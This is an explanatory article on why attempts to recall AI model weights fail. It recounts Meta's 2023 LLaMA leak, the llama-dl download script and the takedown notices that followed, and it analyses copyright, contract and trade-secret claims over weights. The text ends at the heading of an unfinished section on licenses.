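# Failed recalls of AI model weights after leaks and withdrawals

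## What does it mean to withdraw or recall a model?

Recalling an AI model means getting back, deleting or disabling copies that other people already hold. This became a serious problem for developers in 2023, when someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been supplying to researchers who applied for it, and Meta asked websites to take copies down. In early 2024, an unreleased model by the French company Mistral leaked under the name Miqu. Later that year Runway, an American company that makes image and video software, deleted the page where people had been downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Copies of all three models stayed in circulation, mostly because of what a model physically is and how people share models.

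### Weights, and why a copy is complete

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very long list of numbers, its weights. Software sets the weights during training by running through many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. The trained weights are stored in a file. For a leading model, the training that produces this file costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

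OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the sizes of two models the company published for download. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). The smaller has 20.9 billion weights in a 12.8 GiB file, which would fit on a cheap memory stick, and it runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

A copy of a weights file is identical to the original and works just as well with any program that can run the model, many of which are free. It runs without a connection to the developer, so later changes on the developer's servers don't affect it. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, pointed out in its 2024 report on open models that this benefits hospitals and banks, which can use a model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. The lack of a connection also means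 that the developer can't see or moderate what people do with the copy.

Many of the best-known AI products use hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests over the internet through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Anthropic's Claude 4 and the image generator Midjourney v7 among the hosted models, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 among the open-weight models, whose developers have made the weights available for download. The provider of a hosted model can correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off so that no user can run it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

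Weights are distributed if outsiders hold copies of them, whether the developer released them or somebody leaked them. The developer's position afterwards is much the same in both cases, except that a developer who chose to publish had the chance to consider the consequences first. OpenAI did so in its model card for the gpt-oss models, which said that once the models were released, attackers could retrain them for harm and the company would be unable to add safeguards "or to revoke access".

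### Withdrawal and recall

People use "withdraw", "pull" and "recall" loosely for what developers do next, but the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, defines withdrawal and recall separately. In the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent" an AI system that is still in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Recall is any measure aiming to achieve "the return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of a system already "made available to deployers". Lawmakers amended the article in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as an annotated copy of *Article 3* shows.

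Withdrawing a model means ending further supply of its weights from a source one controls, while recalling it means getting back, deleting or disabling copies that others already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper on the benefits and risks of publishing weights, makes the same distinction between a developer's options. The developer can work with the sites that distribute a model to stop further access, but it cannot revoke existing copies.

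The Act's definitions fit a loose file of weights rather badly. Both concern an AI "system", and the Act defines a general-purpose AI "model" separately, as something that others can build into systems. The definition of recall also covers only systems in the hands of "deployers", a term that leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. On a plain reading, a hobbyist's copy on a home computer falls outside it altogether. (What the EU may order developers to do is a separate matter.)

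### The comparison with faulty goods

Both terms come from product safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers consumer goods in general, defines withdrawal almost as the AI Act does, but its definition of recall is narrower and mentions only the return of the product. Return is enough for a physical object, but someone who sends back a file still has a copy, so recalling weights requires deleting or disabling them.

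The regulation also requires manufacturers to mark their products with a type, batch or serial number, or another identifier. In a recall, businesses must use any customer data they have collected to directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, and must publish a notice for the rest. They must normally offer a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, at no cost to the consumer. Consumers therefore learn of the danger and have a reason to give up the product.

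Even so, many dangerous products stay with their owners. American vehicles are among the most traceable consumer goods, because the state registers the owner and the manufacturer must write to that owner within 60 days of reporting a defect to NHTSA, the national road safety agency. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that, for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, owners had on average 65.8 percent of the affected vehicles repaired. The rate is around 87 percent for vehicles up to three years old and falls as vehicles age and change hands and their owners lose touch with the dealer. In the Takata air bag recalls, the largest in US history, up to 30 percent of vehicles counted as unreachable, including some that owners had exported or scrapped without a record.

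Recalls of other goods do no better. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, put the overall correction rate at 65 percent for 865 closed cases at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. That figure includes stock that manufacturers and shops still held, so it doesn't measure how many buyers responded. Recalls worked best when the company could contact buyers directly.

Weights lack nearly all of these advantages. Downloaded copies of a file are ordinarily identical, with no serial numbers to tell them apart, and often nobody has a list of who downloaded one. The holder usually paid nothing, so there is nothing to refund, and the file works as well as it did before the developer withdrew it.

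Unlike cars, model files can be copied easily, and this difference matters more than traceability. Repairing 65 percent of a fleet removes a large part of the hazard, but deleting the same share of a model's copies may not reduce it at all. Owners may have passed their files on before deleting them, and people who still hold the other 35 percent can replace the deleted copies within days.

### How models travel

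Most people get open-weight models from a model hub, a website where anyone can upload or download model files. The largest is Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models there. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which model descends from which, reports that the site had 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026.

A model on a hub normally comes with a license that sets out what users may do with it. Some licenses, such as the Apache 2.0 license on OpenAI's two models, allow almost anything, while others forbid certain uses or restrict redistribution. NTIA noted that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. Laufer and colleagues also found that the licenses on adapted models drift from restrictive terms towards permissive ones, sometimes departing from the original model's terms.

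A developer who wants more control can require users to log in and request access before downloading a model. Hugging Face calls such a model "gated," and its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends gating models that raise dual-use concerns (worries that a useful tool could also do harm) or carry commercial restrictions. Gating gives the developer a record of the first recipients, like a carmaker's register of first owners, but no control over where the file goes after that, as Meta found with LLaMA.

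Hubs are convenient, but models can be distributed without them. With a torrent, downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server from which to remove it. Both leakers and developers use torrents. Mistral, for example, published Mixtral 8x7b this way. NTIA described this method as designed to escape control by any single party.

Many of the files in circulation are altered copies of the developer's originals. Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision, which loses some accuracy but makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, OpenAI's larger model would take up about 218 GiB. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits, which reduced the size to 60.8 GiB. Other people quantize models that were published or leaked at full size. A quantized copy behaves much like the original,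 but its bytes are different, so a search for the original's content hash (a short code computed from a file's bytes, which matches only if the files are identical) will not find it.

A quantized model is one kind of derivative model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and uses open models, counts a model as derived if it was made by further training another model's weights, quantizing them or merging them with others. A model that only borrows another's design or code does not count. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Laufer and colleagues mapped one family in which a single IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's file, thirteen of them by quantizing it. The other 128 were built on other people's versions, and all of them traced back to just two of those eighteen.

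### Four things a developer might want

A developer who has suffered a leak, or regrets a release, could be after several things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

1. Stop new downloads from its own page. This is a withdrawal, and the developer can do it alone in a minute. After a leak it may not apply, since a developer that never published the model has no public page to close.

2. Remove copies on other sites. The developer has to persuade or compel each site that hosts a mirror (somebody else's copy of the files), usually with a takedown notice, a rights holder's formal request for removal, which in the United States falls under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Hubs can and do remove models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still find a copy if anyone has saved one or put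 it up elsewhere.

3. Delete private copies. These sit on laptops, company servers and rented machines, and the developer would need to know who has them and then either win the holders' cooperation or have some way of disabling the file from afar. Size makes a difference here. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where a legal request has somebody to go to. A small model on a home computer offers no such third party.

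4. Reach derivative models. These contain the weights in altered form, under other names and in other people's accounts. Hugging Face has a field in which an uploader can name the model that a derivative came from, and that makes many of them easy to find. But the uploader fills it in, and someone who expects a takedown has every reason to leave it blank. Each derivative, once found, may have mirrors and private copies too.

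Of these four, only ending downloads from the developer's own page is purely a withdrawal. The other three are forms of recall, and achieving one does not achieve the next. A developer could remove the model from every public site while all the private copies kept running, and anyone with a copy could upload it again the following week. A case may therefore count as a success on one of the four and as a failure, or no attempt, on the others.

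In the three main cases, the developers attempted surprisingly little of this. Only Meta attempted a recall, using takedown notices to try to remove copies of LLaMA from other sites. Mistral tried none of the four with Miqu; it left the leaked model online and reportedly asked for attribution. Runway successfully stopped downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its own page and did not pursue copies that others held, so calling this a failed recall would be inaccurate.

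## How did LLaMA's weights leak, and what did Meta get taken down?

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that in Meta's tests, the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on numerous benchmarks. It could run on a single graphics chip that cloud companies rented out for a few dollars an hour, so a person who got hold of the files could use them without a company's budget.

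Meta published the code for running LLaMA but limited the weights to noncommercial research, promising access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. *Complaint* (Kadrey, Silverman and Golden, 2023), a lawsuit over Meta's use of the plaintiffs' books as training data, quotes these terms. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta emailed those it approved a signed link, a web address that itself grants permission to download. They pasted the link into a short program that downloaded the files. Meta posted the instructions on its *LLaMA* page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and copy code.

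So Meta had a list of first recipients, but no technical means of stopping them from passing the files on.

### The leak

Within a week, on Friday, March 3, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the weights. The link "quickly proliferated across the internet", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and there were soon several torrents. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with the official ones and that they matched.

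A link to the leaked weights appeared on Meta's own GitHub page the same day. GitHub lets outsiders propose changes to a project through a "pull request", which other visitors can read whether or not the owner accepts it. Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)* records a pull request on March 3 to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official documentation, and another on March 4 to add links to copies on Hugging Face. Visitors who came to Meta's page for the application form could now find links to download the weights without applying.

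The leaker also left their personal signed link, by mistake, in the download program included in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who found the link, thought that Meta could match it against its list and identify the person. He told a reporter that he would "be shocked" if the company didn't, in an exchange he published as *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Its list may well have identified the leaker, but that would have done little to help Meta get the files back from everyone who had downloaded the torrent.

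### llama-dl

Presser, who goes by "shawwn" online, had started downloading the torrent. He expected it to take more than 16 hours, grew impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. The signed link was among them, and it still worked. He could use it to download LLaMA from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second.

He put the method on GitHub as a repository (a project folder) called llama-dl and announced it on Twitter. An archived copy of shawwn's *llama-dl* lists only two files and no weights. README.md contains instructions and commentary, and llama.sh is a script, a short list of commands that a computer runs to download the weights.

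In the README, Presser reported downloading all four sizes of the model in 19 minutes and 21 seconds, at around 200 megabytes a second. A later version of the page gives the total as 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 gigabytes. He then opened the downloaded folder in a torrent program, which accepted the files at once and began sharing them. Torrent programs check each piece of a file against a content hash, so this showed that the files from Meta's servers were identical to the leaked ones.

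Meta shut the link within about two hours of the announcement. At 2:43 a.m., Presser added a note to the README that "Facebook has closed off this download vector" and that he was moving the files elsewhere. At 3:58 he reported that he had finished. The files were now on R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and he had changed the script to download them from there. Downloads were slower than before, but in his final README he wrote that the full set took 98 minutes, which he put at 3.6 times the speed of the torrent.

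Presser chose Cloudflare's R2 because it doesn't charge for downloads. Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, so hosting a popular file of this size could cost thousands of dollars. With R2, one person could offer LLaMA to the whole internet at little expense, 75 minutes after Meta had cut off the original source. Presser assumed that thousands of people used the script, but he had no count.

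### The takedown requests

Meta first targeted the copies on Hugging Face. According to Wikipedia, it filed takedown requests on March 6 against the repositories linked in the second pull request, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a removal message stating that Meta had requested the takedown of "this published model" as an unauthorized distribution. Vice attributed the message to GitHub, but it more likely came from Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had posted it and Meta's notice about llama-dl came two weeks later. Delangue also warned users against uploading LLaMA's weights. Neither Wikipedia nor Vice gives the number of repositories removed.

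These removals took down copies of the model itself, which the repositories had contained. The links no longer led to a download, but the torrent and Presser's copy on R2 were still available.

The request to GitHub is much better documented, because GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives. OpSec Online LLC sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, on Meta's behalf. It accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content and said that nobody may "exhibit" that content without permission, wording that would suit a notice about a pirated film. The content was LLaMA. Meta claimed to own the copyright or hold exclusive rights to it, though whether copyright covers weights at all is disputed. OpSec asked GitHub to end access to the material, take "appropriate actions" against the account holder and confirm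 both in writing.

The notice gives only llama-dl's address. But GitHub users can "fork" a repository, or copy it to their own account, and hundreds of people had forked this one. The sender claimed to have reviewed a "representative number" of the forks and alleged that most or all of them infringed Meta's rights as much as the original did.

GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of forks, 403 repositories including the original, on March 21, the day after the date on the notice. In a note above the notice, GitHub explained that the network contained more than 100 repositories and that the sender had alleged that all or most of them infringed.

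GitHub removed 403 copies of a small folder containing instructions and a script. None contained any part of LLaMA unless its owner had added it, so GitHub may not have removed a single copy of the model. But each fork pointed to the files and served as a backup in case Presser's own page disappeared, so removing only the original would have achieved very little.

### What the removals left in place

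The script fetched the files from Cloudflare's servers, where a notice to GitHub has no effect. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it as long as those files stayed up. GitHub also had no control over the torrents or the copies on people's own machines.

By March 20, when Meta sent its notice to GitHub, those copies had become much more useful. A reader of llama-dl had reported within days that quantization let him run the 65-billion-parameter model on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on computers without a powerful graphics chip. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023)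 wrote that by March 12 another developer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

Acting faster might have helped Meta a little. It took about two hours to close its own link and three days to approach Hugging Face, but more than two weeks to send the notice about llama-dl. An earlier notice would have prevented some of the downloads that Presser's script made easy, but it would not have stopped anyone willing to leave a torrent running overnight, since the torrent was available before the script.

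Even the removal from GitHub may have been temporary. The llama-dl page seems to have been reachable there again at some later date.

### What people said at the time

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak outright. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy let it "balance responsibility and openness". Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). None of these statements included a request for people who had the weights to delete them.

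Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to prepare for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, quoted by CyberScoop, that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each widely distributed one created another chance of somebody "discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". Clark's argument would apply even if LLaMA itself were harmless, because a danger discovered after a model's distribution is permanent if the developer can't recall the model.

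Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with the model still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". The takedowns arguably made this worse. Removing public copies deters casual misuse, but it most affects people who were inclined to follow the rules anyway. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rights while bad actors would not, and cited a Stanford team that was holding back the weights of Alpaca, its own derivative of LLaMA, while it talked to Meta.

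Others doubted there was much to fear. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet "there don't seem to be any documented cases". Their definition of malicious use was narrow, as The Verge noted, and excluded cheating by students and AI-written spam on websites. Di Ferrante welcomed open models as protection against a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Presser thought language models might become dangerous within ten years but were "not there yet". He also thought his own part hardly mattered because "the torrent isn't going anywhere".

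Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, thought most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version and was more worried about trust. She said that if recipients ignored the terms on which a company shared its work, companies would find it harder to release anything.

There was little early evidence of harm, and some of it may have had nothing to do with the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot called BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, a stricter torrent policy or a faster takedown would not have prevented the hate speech, and the weak point was Meta's approval process or the model itself, which Meta had not trained to refuse requests.

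### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the "leak", a word they put in quotation marks. They wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release, and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand.

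The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and help prevent a few firms from dominating the market. But they objected that a hosted model can be corrected after people abuse it, whereas models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They gave the example of a request for a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note. They offered less evidence of actual misuse, citing people who had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

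Among other things, they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the model's spread and use since the leak. They requested copies of any takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an API or on Meta's own machines, so that it kept control of the weights. They gave Meta until June 15 to respond. They did not ask Meta to get the copies back, which fits with their statement that the model would always be available.

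VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the letter a "nasty gram" that threatened open-source AI in general. If the senators hoped to make Meta more cautious about publishing weights, they failed. Later that month, the press reported that Meta planned to make its next version available for commercial use.

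### Llama 2 and the copies that remain

Meta released that version, Llama 2, on July 18, 2023, four months after paying a contractor to remove links to LLaMA. This time anyone who accepted the license could get the weights. The license gave users the right to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy" and modify the model, and it permitted many commercial uses.

There is only weak evidence that the leak forced Meta to release its models openly. Meta had defended open research from the first week, and the senators' letter noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success. In their *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023), Kadrey, Silverman, Golden and ten other writers who had since joined their lawsuit went further. They accused Meta of using the research-only terms as a pretext and of always intending LLaMA to make money or to prepare the way for a product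 that would, though this is an allegation and not a finding. According to Meta figures quoted in the complaint, more than 100,000 people and organizations had applied for access to the first LLaMA by the time of Llama 2, and "tens of thousands" were using it.

A secure approval process was hardly possible with so many authorized users. Even without the torrent, Meta would have been relying on tens of thousands of recipients not to share the files.

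The original LLaMA's license remained noncommercial after Llama 2 came out, but Meta had less reason to enforce it because people who wanted one of its models could now legally get a newer one. In their December 2023 filing, Kadrey and colleagues stated that the leaked models "have continued to circulate".

Some copies are, or were until recently, on Hugging Face, which had complied with Meta's requests. A page there titled *origin llama 7b*, which was online in 2025, offers "the original weights" of the smallest model. Its uploader asks people to use it only if Meta has already granted them access and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. The request includes no check that they have. The uploader of another copy, *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, offers to delete it if it breaks "some policies that I don't know". Featherless, a company that runs models for customers, has a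 catalogue entry titled *jeffwan/llama-7b-hf* (2023), which dates what appears to be the same copy to March 27, 2023, one week after Meta's notice to GitHub. The company still listed it in mid-2026.

Original LLaMA weights have been publicly available under their own name for more than three years. A takedown notice would probably work easily on an uploader who volunteers to remove the file, so the copy's survival suggests that Meta stopped looking, or stopped caring, fairly early.

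### How far the recall got

Meta's takedown efforts were most successful on its own servers. It closed the leaked link within hours, ending the only unauthorized supply it controlled. But it did not withdraw LLaMA, and applicants it approved continued to download new copies from its servers.

Meta's takedown requests to other sites succeeded only partly and briefly. Hugging Face and GitHub both complied, and GitHub acted within about a day and removed more than the single address in the notice. But the pages Meta named accounted for little of the distribution. New copies appeared on Hugging Face within weeks, and there is no sign that Meta pursued them persistently.

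As far as its public statements and the known takedown notices show, Meta did not pursue private copies. It had the names of approved applicants and could have written to them, but they were entitled to the files. It had no list of the people who had downloaded the torrent.

The GitHub notice and the message that Delangue posted both concerned LLaMA itself rather than derivative models. The 402 forks on GitHub were copies of a script, so they don't count as derivatives. Stanford's decision to hold back Alpaca's weights shows that Meta's license had some force with an identifiable university team, even without a takedown notice, but it had none with an anonymous user who had a copy of the torrent.

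## Does copyright let a developer pull its weights back?

Copyright can help a developer remove weights from many websites, but probably not from people who have already downloaded them. American law gives websites a strong reason to remove material before a copyright dispute is settled, so Meta got llama-dl taken down without proving that it owned a copyright. To recover private copies, Meta would have had to sue the people who held them. It might have lost, because legal scholars who have studied the question mostly doubt that copyright covers weights.

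### The takedown procedure

A website can owe damages when its users upload other people's work. GitHub puts the possible cost of a single infringement claim at up to $150,000. Under section 512, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site gains a "safe harbor" from such damages if it cooperates with rights holders. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the steps:

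1. The rights holder, or an agent such as Meta's contractor, sends the site a notice. It must identify the work and tell the site where to find the infringing material. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and swears under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner.

2. The site removes the material or blocks access to it "expeditiously". The law sets no number of hours, but larger sites generally have to act faster.

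3. The site tells the uploader what it has removed.

4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. This requires a name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court.

5. The site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the rights holder reports that it has sued the uploader.

No judge is involved unless the rights holder sues. GitHub says it does little more than check that a notice is complete, and leaves the parties and their lawyers to argue over whether the claim is valid. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim can owe the other side damages and legal fees, but a developer who sincerely believes it owns its weights runs little risk while the law is unsettled.

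Sites may also ignore a notice. The Copyright Office stresses that compliance is voluntary and that a site that refuses loses only its safe harbor. A notice therefore works best on companies that fear an American lawsuit, and a foreign site with no American users has little reason to respond.

### What a notice reaches

The safe harbor covers four kinds of service: carrying internet traffic, temporarily storing it, hosting users' files, and linking to material elsewhere. All but the carriers must respond to takedown notices to keep their protection. A hub with a copy of LLaMA is a host. The llama-dl repository held only a script, not the weights, but a notice can also identify a link to infringing material, so Meta may still have been able to use one against the repository.

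An internet provider whose customers share a torrent is a carrier and has no file to delete. A court can order it to close a customer's account or block a specific foreign site, but not much else. People who keep the weights on their own laptops aren't service providers, and the developer would have to sue them. The U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2011) lists remedies that include injunctions and the "impounding and disposition of infringing articles". This is the closest copyright law comes to a recall, but the developer has to find each holder first. It can get a subpoena requiring a site to identify an alleged infringer, which helps against a person who posted the weights but much less against thousands who downloaded them from a torrent.

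A developer also has to find and report each new upload. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that the law does not require a site to monitor its service for infringement. Sites must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but a different user can still post the same file.

GitHub's policy on forks leaves much of this work to the rights holder. When GitHub disables a repository, it normally leaves the forks online, because they belong to other users who may have changed them or have a right to use the material. The rights holder is supposed to investigate the forks and name those that infringe. If a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them when the notice includes a standard sentence stating that all or most of the forks infringe. Meta's notice included this sentence almost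 word for word.

### Presser's draft reply

Ten days after the removal, Presser had a draft counter-notice that an AI model had written. The prompt contained Meta's notice and asked for a reply arguing that networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. The published text, dated March 31, 2023, is a template with blanks for the sender's name and address.

It is unclear whether Presser ever sent a completed counter-notice, and the template alone doesn't show that he did. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the company publishes every complete counter-notice after removing personal information. The apparent return of llama-dl to GitHub would be consistent with a counter-notice that Meta left unanswered, but there could be other explanations.

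The draft gave four reasons why LLaMA could not be copyrighted.

According to the draft, most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain, so nobody could own the resulting model. This confuses publicly available data with data that is free of copyright. Later in 2023, Kadrey and colleagues sued Meta over the use of their books. A new work based on public domain material can also have its own copyright, as a modern translation of Homer does.

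A better argument is that Meta cannot derive a copyright in the weights from data that mostly belongs to others. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) considered whether a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. American law protects a compilation only if somebody selected or arranged the contents creatively, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping the web and filtering it automatically is enough. Even if the dataset were protected, its copyright might not extend to the weights, because the model would have to be "substantially similar" to the dataset to count as a derivative work.

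Developers also have good reason not to make this argument, since copyright owners are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their work. In the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a company behind Stable Diffusion, the UK High Court held that the model's weights were not "infringing copies", according to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*. The court was considering Getty's rights in its photographs, not any rights Stability might have in the weights.

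Copyright protects how an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. According to the draft, LLaMA learns from facts, but so does the author of a history book. Copyright in the weights depends on whether a person expressed anything in them.

Henderson and Lemley think people probably did not author the weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. They compare this with the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated text and images, which likens a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. The Office won't register material if a machine rather than a person determined its expression. This lack of a human author is probably the strongest objection to Meta's copyright claim.

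Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only one way, or very few, because protecting it would give someone control of the idea. The draft's claim that this applies to LLaMA is the weakest of its legal arguments about the weights themselves. Training is partly random, so two runs can produce models with different weights but similar abilities. Meta's weights are therefore not the only way to build a language model of that kind, though they may be the only way to reproduce LLaMA exactly.

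The draft's argument about functionality was stronger. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and Henderson and Lemley think weights probably fall within that exclusion because their purpose is to turn inputs into outputs.

A developer could reply that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros of a finished computer program, even though object code, like weights, is functional and hard for people to read. An American appeals court accepted this in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. The developer could also point out that in the cases where courts allowed copying of functional elements, the defendants had generally copied part of a program, such as its interface, while people who download weights copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of instructions that a programmer wrote, and no programmer wrote the weights.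 That seems right, but no court has tested it.

Copyright more plausibly covers the code a developer supplies for running its model than the weights themselves. But copyright in that code gives the developer little control over the weights, because users can run them with other software, as LLaMA users did with llama.cpp.

### What courts and officials have decided

Recent opinion still leans against copyright in weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal practice guide, says trained weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright or a patent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), an August paper, reaches the same conclusion about copyright but says there is "no settled precedent".

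The clearest ruling so far comes from China, where a court protected a developer's model under unfair competition law, not copyright law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters. It sued Yiruike, the operator of a rival app, over a similar effect. The court found the two models highly alike in their architecture and internal data, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment for Douyin on March 31, 2025, reasoning that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, as the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports. This approach is useful against a competitor that can be identified and sued, but it would be much harder to apply to a hobbyist who has a leaked file and sells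 nothing.

A developer might also be able to use EU law, which gives people who invest in building a database a separate right in it, even if the contents lack the originality that copyright requires. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests treating weights as a database of "independently retrievable" numbers. That argument is weak, since a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

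A developer might try to claim copyright in its weights under an unusual British rule that protects some computer-generated works. According to AIMultiple's *Generative AI copyright*, the UK government proposed removing that protection in March 2026, but the protection remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a takedown notice for weights was valid. Such a ruling is unlikely because hosts usually comply, and an anonymous uploader who wants to object must give their name and agree to be sued. The developer also has reason to avoid a ruling. If an uploader objected, it would have to either let the copy return or sue and risk a judgment that made its future notices useless. For an American work, it would also have to apply for registration before suing, and the Copyright Office refuses to register purely machine-made material.

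### Contracts and trade secrets

A developer without a copyright could still sue for breach of contract. Meta, for example, had a plausible claim against any approved applicant who leaked LLaMA. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Strangers who downloaded the torrent had no agreement with Meta, and neither did anyone they passed the file to.

The same problem affects models that developers publish themselves. Users must accept terms before downloading Llama from Meta's official pages, but Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* includes the trained weights in Meta's "proprietary" materials. Meta can ask users to agree to that description, but the description doesn't create a property right that binds everyone else.

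Even people who accepted the terms might have a defense. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ML Genius v. Google*, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a website's contract claim that Google had copied its transcriptions of song lyrics, which the website did not own. In 2024 a California judge rejected a similar attempt by the social network X to stop a company from collecting and selling X users' public posts. Other courts have been more willing to allow contract claims, so the outcome could depend on where the developer sues.

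Trade secret law can apply to people who are not bound by a contract. It protects valuable information whose owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and in the United States it can cover people who obtain the information knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody took it improperly. A person who downloaded LLaMA on the first day, aware of the leak, might have been at some legal risk. But the protection depends on secrecy, which is hard to claim once anyone can download the files. A defendant could also have cited the senators' criticism of Meta's safeguards to argue that Meta had not taken reasonable steps. Trade secret law does not protect weights that a developer has deliberately published.

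According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use by the end of 2024, though platforms had suspended some accounts. Lawmakers have nevertheless relied on these terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the model's ability to label AI-generated content. The licensee must then stop using the model. This might work on a company with a known address, but a provider can't revoke the license of a user it doesn't know about.

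### Licenses that cannot be revoked

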